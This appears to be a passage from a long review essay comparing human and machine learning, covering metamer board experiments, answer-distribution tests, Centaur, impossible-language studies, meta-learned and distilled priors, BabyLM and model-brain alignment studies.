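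The player sees a seven-by-seven grid of tiles. One is red and the rest are covered. Clicking on a covered tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles form a pattern that follows one of eight abstract rules, such as symmetry, a rectangle, a zigzag or a shape and its copy. A player who has noticed that a pattern is symmetrical can use each red tile on one side to find another on the other side. A player who has only noticed that red tiles tend to cluster will try the neighbouring tiles.

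For each rule, the researchers built a matching set of boards that had similar statistics but did not come from the rule:

1. They trained a network to predict the colour of one hidden tile from the other 48.
2. They started with a random board, hid one tile and recoloured it at random, using the probabilities that the network predicted.
3. They did the same for every other tile, and went through the whole board 20 times.

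They called the results "metamers", a term from colour vision for lights that have different physical compositions but look the same. The two sets matched on the number of red tiles, how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, and a similar measure for groups of three, with exceptions for the pyramid and symmetry boards.

People did better on the rule-based boards than on the metamers, while the main network, trained by reinforcement learning on each kind of board, did better on the metamers. People beat the network on seven of the eight rules. The network beat people on seven of the eight sets of metamers, but its overall lead there could have been chance (p = 0.341). Three other network designs, including a transformer, the type used in language models, also did better on the metamers than on the rule-based boards.

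The mistakes on individual boards are more informative than these averages. On a partly completed symmetrical board, the network tended to click on a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people clicked on one that had to be red. Some networks trained only on boards made from rules even did better on metamers, which they had never seen, than on new boards from their own training rule. That result is hard to explain if the networks were just too weak to learn the game. They seem to have learned something about the boards that differs from what a person would have learned.

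Kumar and colleagues point out some limits to this result. The metamers came from a neural network, so they may contain regularities that suit other neural networks. People already had a lifetime's knowledge of shapes such as rectangles. The result also had exceptions. People did no better on symmetry than on its metamers, and the main network did better on rectangles and crosses than on their metamers. The networks were small and had learned only this game. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on large datasets might give even a simple design a preference for abstract rules, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about language models. It is good evidence that two learners can do well on the same task with different inductive biases, and it provides a way to test for this in larger systems.

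### The spread of answers

Some questions have no single right answer, and people's disagreements are then part of the behaviour a human-like machine would have to match. Let P(x) be the probability that a person gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that a machine does. If a judge sees one answer that is equally likely to come from either, the best possible judge will be right with probability

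½ + ¼ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose 60 per cent of people say an action is permissible and 40 per cent say it isn't, while a machine always says it is. Although the machine always gives the most popular answer, a judge who attributes every "no" to a person and every "yes" to the machine will be right 70 per cent of the time. With ten independent questions of this kind, the judge would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, because a person would agree with the majority on all ten only about one time in 165.

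Standard benchmarks usually hide this difference, because they mark each answer against one official label. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official label only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model that scored 100 per cent on these benchmarks would therefore behave less like a person than one that scored 70 per cent by disagreeing with the labels where people do.

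Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, compared answers on a larger scale. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including describing pictures, giving the first word that comes to mind and naming the objects in a scene. Judges then saw a response and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Their accuracy, averaged across human and machine responses, was 56.5 per cent for picture captions and conversations and 52.5 per cent for word associations. By the formula above, these figures set only a minimum for the difference between the two sets of answers. Simple machine-learning programs judged much more accurately than people did, so the real difference was larger.

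The ability to pass for human also had almost no correlation with standard measures of performance. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was slightly better at imitating people than ChatGPT-3.5. When Blenderbot talked to another machine, judges took it for a person 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for conversations between two people. The latest version of the study dates from September 2025, but most of the systems it tested are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The weak correlation still matters because it shows that becoming more capable and becoming more human-like can be different kinds of progress.

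People and a language model can produce the same spread of answers for different reasons, a difficulty that doesn't arise when comparing scores. When 40 per cent of people say no to a question, most of them may hold that view firmly and would say no again tomorrow. A model that says no in 40 per cent of repeated runs is changing its answer at random. Asking the same people and the same model several times would show whose answers are stable.

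### Centaur

Developers can train a model directly to match the spread of human choices. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained an existing language model further on Psych-101, a large collection of choices that people had made in psychological experiments. The loss has the same form as in ordinary text prediction, except that the model predicts each choice from what the participant had seen and done.

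Binz and colleagues proposed Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in experiments, as a foundation model of human cognition. Centaur does best when it gives each option the probability with which people choose it, including options that are mistakes. Its predictions matched human choices across a broad range of experiments.

Critics have mostly objected to that last step. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition" because it doesn't propose any mechanism for how people make choices. This objection would apply even if Centaur's predictions were perfect. The paper also argues that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people, so a good fit to human choices is little evidence about minds in particular.

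Two programs can predict a person's choices equally well but work differently. Suppose that a person playing two slot machines stays with the same one 80 per cent of the time after a win and 40 per cent of the time after a loss. One program might estimate how well each machine pays, using only the latest result. Another might just store the two percentages. If both assign the same probability to each choice, they fit the data equally well, and more data of this kind will never distinguish them. An experimenter could distinguish them by announcing that the losing machine had just been repaired, because the news could change the first program's estimate of that machine, and the second program has no such estimate.

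*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching outputs can't distinguish a cognitive system from a non-cognitive one, and that Centaur's supporters have assumed functionalism without defending it. The first point is right and is essentially Block's. "Functionalism" is a less apt label, because the view that matching choices is enough is closer to behaviourism.

These objections are strong against treating Centaur as an explanation of human thought, but it is still useful as a measuring instrument. If a psychologist's theory predicts choices much less well than Centaur does, the theory must have missed some regularity in them. Centaur's success is also evidence against the practical claim for the kind of experiment it covers, since a system that learned from text and then from records of other people's decisions can reproduce much of what people do there. The definitional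 claim is unaffected, because Centaur learned human errors by training on them, and as Yudkowsky observed about text prediction in general, an observer can predict a mistake without being prone to it.

### What makes a comparison fair

Ying and colleagues summarise Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance, what a person or machine does on a test, and competence, what they are able to do. The way an experimenter gives a test can make performance differ from competence. Someone who multiplies badly in their head may do it perfectly on paper, so an experimenter who allowed only one group to use paper would learn little about the difference between the groups.

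Ying and colleagues cite later studies that make similar points about language models. Hu and Frank showed in 2024 that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's ability. Hu and Levy showed in 2023 that asking a model a question is not equivalent to measuring the probabilities it gives to text. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether "the keys to the cabinet is" is grammatical, or can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Asking also requires the model to understand the question and talk about grammar.

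The results of the experiments in this section depend on how the people and machines were prepared. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its five-minute games with the persona prompt and 36 per cent without it, so the results with the basic prompt badly understated what the model could do. The human witnesses received no persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have equalled the model if they too had played a slang-using introvert. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained on each kind of board, while people had only a short explanation of the game. The results are still useful, but these differences affect what they are evidence of.

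In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways researchers can judge machines unfairly by human standards. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is overlooking an incidental factor that stops a model from showing what it can do. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is denying that a strategy is genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. They also warn against the opposite bias, crediting a model with human qualities without good reason.

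Auxiliary oversight is easier to correct, because an experimenter can change the prompt, allow more working or measure the ability in another way, and see whether the model still fails. o1 still had difficulty with improbable answers even though it could write out its reasoning, so the difficulty is harder to attribute to how the researchers posed the questions. Letting the model run code would test a different ability, much as giving people a calculator would.

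To avoid mechanistic chauvinism, a researcher needs a standard of competence that doesn't mention how people do the task. One such standard is whether the strategy works across the full range of cases the ability is supposed to cover. By this standard, the network that clicked on a tile that had to be blue was playing badly. On the metamer boards, where there was no rule to find, its statistical approach worked at least as well as the human one, and marking it down for ignoring abstract rules would be chauvinism. Someone who holds the definitional claim can still say that the network's play was not human-like on either kind of board, because that claim is about the method.

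## Training experiments that change what a learner assumes

When psychologists compare learners who have already learned, they often can't tell whether a difference comes from the learners' biases or from their experience. The people in the tile experiment, for example, had seen rectangles all their lives. With a network, a researcher can change only the training data or the starting weights and see which generalisations change. They can also try to build a human bias into a network and check whether it then generalises as people do, which tests whether a human way of learning can exist outside a human brain.

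### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. On this view, grammatical rules apply to phrases nested inside other phrases and never depend on counting words, so no child could naturally acquire a language in which a verb's ending always came four words after the verb. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, the models lack the bias that gave human languages their form, and their fluency in English is little evidence of how children learn it.

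Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, found that Chomsky and his allies had cited only one experiment for this claim, in which Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained an older type of network on reversed sentences and other distortions of English. Kallini and colleagues made a wider range of impossible languages. For the first group, they shuffled each sentence into a new random order every time, into one fixed order for all sentences of the same length, or only within short stretches. For the second, they reversed all or part of each sentence. For the third, they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

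They trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each language and measured its perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 did best on ordinary English and worst on random order. The fixed shuffles were nearly as hard as random order, and shuffles over short stretches were easier than those over long ones. The reversed languages and those with displaced markers were only slightly harder than their English-like controls.

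Because those last differences were small, Kallini and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the verb's marker in the correct place. It was highest when the marker came right after the verb, but the models also learned the counting rules.

Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease is therefore false for GPT-2 small, but the result doesn't show that the network has the same bias as humans. Kallini and colleagues suspect that it learns a language more easily when nearby words help to predict one another. Shuffling a whole sentence destroys that pattern, while reversing it keeps neighbouring words together, which would explain why GPT-2 learned reversed English so easily.

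The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiments never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the control language, the marker comes right after the verb, which a learner could treat as a counting rule with a count of zero. A better control would put the marker at the end of the phrase that follows the verb, however many words that phrase contains. If GPT-2 learned this rule more easily than one that requires counting to four, that would be much better evidence of a human-like preference.

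### Replies, other languages and larger models

Chomsky's defenders accept the measurements but dispute what they mean. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that randomly ordered words have no structure and so aren't a language, even an impossible one. It attributes the remaining differences to the complexity of the rules. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews the literature and similarly concludes that models often learn real languages and many impossible ones equally well, and that the harder ones are just more complex or random. This explains the pattern in GPT-2 well, but it also means that the networks don't learn everything equally well. They are biased towards simple, local patterns, and people may share that bias and have others.

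English is also only one language, and a network with the human bias should learn every real language more easily than every impossible one. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that real languages were generally easier for GPT-2 small, but that the two groups overlapped. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in stretches of three tokens. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compared the differences between real languages with the differences between each language and its own impossible versions, and found that GPT-2 learned a language about as easily as its impossible versions. These comparisons are only moderate evidence against a human-like bias, because perplexity also depends on how much information each token carries, which varies between languages for reasons unrelated to how easily a child could learn them.

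By contrast, a later paper, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), reported a far larger gap between natural and reversed text than Kallini and colleagues had found. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed text. However, the experiment trained only one model on each language, so it can't show how much the result would vary from run to run.

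In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models would behave differently. They compared GPT-2 with Llama and Qwen models and concluded that, with scale, models perform nearly as well on impossible languages as on real ones. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on a distorted language than on its control.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
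|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens before odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

The gaps shrink, but size is only one possible reason. The larger models had already learned English before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the distorted text, so their task was more like an adult English speaker learning Pig Latin than a child learning a first language. Comparing Qwen models with one another is fairer, because all of them already knew English. For the fixed shuffle, the gap was 21.8 per cent at half a billion weights, 22.5 per cent at seven billion and 17.0 per cent at 14 billion, so increasing the size from half a billion to seven billion brought no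 improvement.

The comparison also depends on the measure. In terms of loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the fixed shuffle adds about 15 per cent for GPT-2 (ln 36.79 against ln 23.24) and about 17 per cent for the largest Qwen model (ln 2.89 against ln 2.47). By this measure, the gap between the two languages is no smaller for the larger model. The late verb marker adds about 9 per cent to GPT-2's loss but only about 1 per cent to Qwen's, so for counting rules the larger model's gap almost disappears on either measure.

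Counting rules matter most to Chomsky's argument, and for these rules his claim is close to true of large pre-trained models. This supports the premise that language models and people have different statistical learning models. It does little to support the practical claim, because a learner that could also have learned backwards English may still learn ordinary English perfectly. Calling these languages "impossible" also overstates how certain we are that people can't learn them. Nobody has raised a child on these languages, and Kallini and colleagues point out that linguists don't agree on where the boundary between possible and impossible languages lies.

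### Training a network to combine words as people do

Impossible-language experiments change the training data to reveal the bias a network already has. Other researchers have tried to give networks a human bias. One target is systematicity, the ability to use a new word in combinations nobody has demonstrated. A child who learns the word "skip" can also understand "skip backwards" and "skip twice". In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability and so can't be good models of the mind.

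Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, first measured the ability in people. They taught 25 participants an invented language whose sentences stood for rows of coloured circles. Suppose "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green one. Somebody who understands "fep" will answer "wif fep" with three green circles. After 14 examples, participants gave exactly the right answer to new instructions 80.7 per cent of the time. Many of their errors followed a pattern. Some participants treated every word as the name of one circle, and others kept the circles in the order of the words when the rule required a different order.

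Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer, with no built-in grammar, on a long series of small tasks, each with a new, randomly generated grammar. In each task the network received some examples and had to respond to a new instruction. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn to work them out from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the final test.

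When the network sampled answers from its own probabilities, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, close to the human figure. This network came from the most systematic of ten training runs. It also made both kinds of error that people made, though treating each word as one circle accounted for 56.3 per cent of its errors and 24.4 per cent of people's.

Lake and Baroni put such errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them, which makes the resemblance in errors less surprising. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses much worse. Its log-likelihood was −496.9, compared with −358.1 for the version trained with errors. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the model gave higher probability to what people did. A symbolic program with the human biases written in by hand scored −357.2, practically the same as the version trained with errors.

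The experiment therefore answers Fodor and Pylyshyn by showing that an ordinary network can learn to combine words systematically. It is weaker evidence about where human biases come from. Lake and Baroni say their method models adults' skills, not how adults acquired them. The network also needed a great many practice tasks designed to teach this one skill, whereas the participants already had it.

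### Moving a Bayesian prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer a bias they had specified exactly. They adapted it from a Bayesian program by Yang and Piantadosi, which learns simple artificial languages from a few examples. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B" allows ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. The program builds rules from a small set of operations, such as joining and repeating, and gives a higher prior probability to rules that need fewer operations.

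The transfer works as follows:

1. Draw a language at random from the prior, so that simple languages come up more often.
2. Generate two sets of strings from it, one for training and one for testing.
3. Copy the network and train the copy to predict the next symbol in the training strings.
4. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
5. Adjust the starting weights of the original network so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would make fewer errors.
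6. Repeat with another language, 25,000 times in all.

This is the metalearning method that Griffiths had compared with evolution, with languages drawn from the prior as its tasks.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the result on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach the same score, but the network with the new starting weights needed about as many as the program. It also learned each language in at most five minutes, while the program took between a minute and seven days.

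They then trained the network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, far more than the Bayesian program could handle. The transferred bias lowered perplexity only slightly, from 19.75 for a standard network to 19.66. As expected, the bias helped more when data were scarce. In the preprint of the same paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the bias and 57.4 without it. The bias also helped with sentences that string several phrases together, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

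To check that they had transferred the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths ran the process again with a prior that lacked the operation for repetition. As they had predicted, the resulting network was much worse at artificial languages that needed repetition. The effects on English were less predictable. They had expected removing another operation, which links separate parts of a string, to weaken the network's tendency to predict a sentence it had just seen, but the tendency stayed about the same.

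### Whether the network really acquired the prior

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, deny that McCoy and Griffiths's network has a Bayesian prior. In a Bayesian learner, the prior affects every judgement because the learner weighs it against the data each time. McCoy and Griffiths changed only the network's starting point. After that, the network reduces its prediction loss in the usual way, and nothing in the loss favours simple rules.

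The objection is partly about terminology, since starting weights count as an inductive bias even if they aren't strictly a prior. But the difference also affects what the network learns. McCoy and Griffiths had limited training on each small set of strings to between 6 and 15 passes. When Well and colleagues extended it to 55, the network fitted its training strings more closely but became worse at predicting new ones. A Bayesian learner would normally resist this overfitting, because its prior keeps penalizing needlessly complicated rules.

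They also tested a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The original score considered only the 25 most frequent strings, many of which the network had seen in training. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 As, the network had a perfect score on this measure. But it predicted the end correctly only for strings with up to 38 As, and stopped too early on every longer one. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any number of As.

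In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that this kind of training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simple rules. Training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. A network with a rough counter would do well on short strings but make errors on long ones, which fits the failure that Well and colleagues found.

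These results show that McCoy and Griffiths gave the network a useful bias that resembles the intended one within a limited range, but they didn't reproduce the Bayesian learner. The results don't show whether the network became more human, because nobody compared its errors on the artificial languages with people's. A person matching 39 As with 39 Bs without writing anything down might also lose count.

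It is still unclear how starting weights can hold a bias. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained for rapid learning have a regular geometric structure in their weights, across different designs and kinds of task. The structure was much less robust in networks that had become fast learners through ordinary pre-training. Two learners might therefore be equally quick but encode their biases differently.

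### Teaching a language model to update its beliefs

Changing the starting weights requires training a network from scratch. Researchers can instead use a Bayesian program to teach an existing language model, as Linlu Qiu and colleagues did in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In each round of a flight recommendation task, their models guessed which of three flights a simulated customer would prefer and were then told the customer's choice.

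A good guesser has to infer the customer's preferences. Suppose a customer is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about speed. A customer who cares mainly about price picks the cheapest flight 90 per cent of the time, and one who cares mainly about speed picks it 30 per cent of the time. If the customer picks the cheapest flight once, the odds are three to one that they care mainly about price. If they do so again, the odds are nine to one. Ordinary language models improved much less over the rounds than a program that did this calculation.

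Qiu and colleagues then trained the models to imitate the program's guesses, including early guesses that turned out to be wrong. This worked better than training them on the customer's actual choices. A customer's choice can depend on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred, whereas the program's guess is always reasonable given the evidence so far. The improvement carried over to tasks such as recommending hotels, so the models had learned more than facts about flights.

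Bayesian teaching trains a language model to update rationally, though not necessarily as people do, since they often depart from Bayes' rule. It shows that further training can change how a language model generalises without changing the network's design. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues more generally that, because metalearning can produce networks that carry out Bayesian inference, a network trained this way should be able to reproduce any behaviour that a Bayesian model captures. If that is right, Bayesian accounts of human thinking give no reason to believe that such thinking depends on a particular kind of hardware.

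### Learning from as much language as a child

A network with a suitable bias should need less data. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on an amount of language that a child could realistically encounter. The main track allows fewer than 100 million words, and a smaller track fewer than 10 million (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). The organisers want cheaper training methods and models whose results are more likely to apply to people. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

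BLiMP, a standard test, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't, as with "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" and "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Small models can learn a good deal of grammar under these limits. This weakens the argument that children must be born with grammar because they hear too little language to work it out.

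The winning methods, however, borrow little from how children learn. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 challenge ranked performance on language tasks separately from human-likeness. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide was adjusted during training. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word. Training on more childlike data doesn't reliably help either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a finding that speech to children did not consistently improve models' grammar in English, French or German.

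Giving a network a human limitation can have mixed effects too. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) made a transformer's memory of recent words fade, as people's does. The network learned language better from BabyLM's data but became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. The improved learning fits Griffiths's view that human limits shape good learning. The worse predictions show that a more human memory doesn't make all of a network's behaviour more human.

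The word limit also makes these models look more childlike than they are. The rules set no limit on computation and allow ten passes through the data, so a model in the main track can process a billion words. The model also receives written text already divided into words and sentences, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. Children may have a head start, though, because *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) requires models to begin with random weights and, if Griffiths is right about evolution, no child begins that way.

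### One child's view

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (*Science*, 2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues addressed the lack of sights and objects. Their data came from one Australian boy, who wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, along with transcripts of what people said to him.

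The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made these lists more similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they did not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the lists for the word and for images of balls gradually become more similar. The network had no built-in assumption that words refer to whole objects, or that different objects usually have different names, though psychologists have proposed that children rely on such assumptions.

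In the main test, the network was given a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. Across 22 words it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It could also match some words to pictures from outside the boy's videos, though less accurately. General associative learning can therefore connect some words with things, using only a small part of what one child saw and heard.

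The experiment doesn't show that the boy learned this way. The network learned mostly names for things that are easy to see, and it received transcripts instead of sounds. It couldn't reach for the ball, ask what something was called or notice when somebody misunderstood it. It could follow a speaker's gaze only through what the video happened to show. Frank's finding about accelerating returns suggests also testing whether such models learn their thousandth word from fewer examples than their tenth.

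### A human bias outside a human brain

McCoy and Griffiths's two networks differed only in their starting weights, yet one learned the artificial languages from far fewer examples. This strongly supports part of the original argument, because it shows that a learner's bias can determine what it learns from limited experience. But the bias worked in an artificial network, so it did not depend on neurons, a body or a childhood. So even if the definitional claim is right, machines may lack human-like intelligence only because of how engineers build them now.

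So far the transfers have covered only artificial languages and short tasks, a small part of what a child brings to learning. They also can't refute the practical claim, because it concerns learners with a different model, and a network that behaves like a person because researchers gave it a human bias isn't a counterexample. The practical claim would gain support if engineers could get human generalisation only by installing human biases, but there is some evidence that they can get it in other ways. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that human-like ways of combining familiar parts can result from specially designed practice tasks, as in Lake and Baroni's experiment, but also appear in large language models trained on ordinary text. Predicting enough varied text may itself provide that practice, since passages often introduce an unfamiliar name or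 rule that the model has to use a few lines later.

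## Comparisons of the internal representations of models and brains

A network that combines words as people do may still work quite differently inside. Researchers can record every activation in the network, which is the number that each artificial neuron produces for a given input. They can also record brain activity, though much more crudely, while people read or hear the same words. If the two sets of recordings have a similar structure, people and machines may have learned to represent language in similar ways.

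### How researchers compare a model with a brain

Many studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) used recordings of seven people who listened to autobiographical stories in a scanner. The comparison works as follows:

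1. Give the language model the same stories and record its activations for each word.
2. Delay the activations by about two to eight seconds, because blood flow takes time to respond to brain activity.
3. For each voxel, use nine stories to find the weights w that best predict the voxel's response y from the activations x.
4. Use those weights to predict the responses to another story, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

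The third step uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for thousands of activations to fit the noise in the recordings.

Many studies then divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could get given the noise in the recordings. If the correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.5, the final score is 0.6. Some researchers estimate the ceiling by playing one person the same story several times, as in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025). Others measure how well a person's brain responses can be predicted from other people's, as in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025). The two methods can give different ceilings, because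 a response may be perfectly repeatable in one person and absent in everyone else.

Representational similarity analysis compares which items each system represents as alike, without fitting a map from one system to the other. Suppose the brain's responses to "dog" and "wolf" resemble each other more than either resembles its response to "teapot". If the same is true of a model's activations, the two systems represent the relationships between these words similarly, even though voxels and artificial neurons are very different. Researchers make a table for each system of the similarities between all pairs of items, then calculate how closely the tables match. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) used this method because it had too few items per person to fit a regression.

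Two systems' tables of how similarly they represent each pair of images can match even when the systems respond to different features. If every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass, a system that responds to shape and one that responds to the colour green will both group the animals together. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows with simulations that confounds in the images can produce high similarity scores between two systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways.

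### Next-word prediction and the brain

The best-known study of this kind is by Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), who tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion weights, accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain responses better, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained networks with random weights predicted brain responses surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer design was somewhat brain-like. If these interpretations were right, people and language models would share the objective and part of the design of a statistical learning model.

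Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). In one set, people had read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so they might fit the map on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and test it on the third. But brain signals change slowly, so the response to the third sentence resembles the responses to its neighbours whatever the sentences mean. Feghhi and colleagues built features that encoded only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were. With the same random division, these features predicted the brain responses better than GPT2-XL did.

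They then kept whole passages out of the fitting, which makes such features useless, and asked what else could explain GPT2-XL's success. The model now explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the total variance in the responses, before correction for noise. The table shows how much of that 3 to 4 per cent simpler features could also explain. A static word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in the same way in every sentence.

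| Features, added one after another | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Separate embeddings for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Length and position alone accounted for at least 98 per cent of what the untrained network explained, so its score is not evidence that its design resembles the brain.

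The overlap means that these recordings can't show whether GPT2-XL and the brain have only these simple features in common or are similar in a deeper way. Two systems that both worked out the meaning of a sentence would also both have information about its words. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a word's position may matter partly because the brain builds up meaning as a sentence goes on.

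The 2026 study also retested the link with next-word prediction, using 36 of the original models. The correlation was significant only when the comparison included static word embeddings, which do badly at both tasks. Among models that use context, it was not significant in any of the three sets of recordings. Hadidi and colleagues limit this conclusion to those sets. They reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found only one that had divided its data at random, and they note that studies with longer stories and more data often find a positive correlation. The best-known evidence that brains and language models share an objective therefore no longer supports that claim, although nobody has refuted it.

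Hosseini and colleagues reported that language models predict brain responses well even after training on about as much language as a child receives, but they also divided their data at random, so the same flaw affects their result.

Later work supports the match between models and brains but questions whether prediction explains it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted the brain responses of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, so the match is not limited to English. But prediction could not explain why some layers of a network match the brain better than others, because surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, did not reproduce the pattern across layers. A measure of how far each layer compresses information did not reproduce it either.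 The match may instead arise because both brains and models carry stable information about what words mean. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes a similar explanation, that training on text leads networks to discover generally useful features of language, some of which the brain also uses.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs, objectives and data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and text to the shadows, and think that large networks are learning to represent the reality that produces them.

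Their main test used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, the researchers found the k other pictures that the vision model represented as most similar to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model and counted how many neighbours appeared on both lists. If Vᵢ and Lᵢ are the two lists for item i, the score for n items is

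(1/n) Σ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it tended to share with a vision model. But the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that the models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would share an average of about 0.1 by chance. The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but most of the neighbours were still different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

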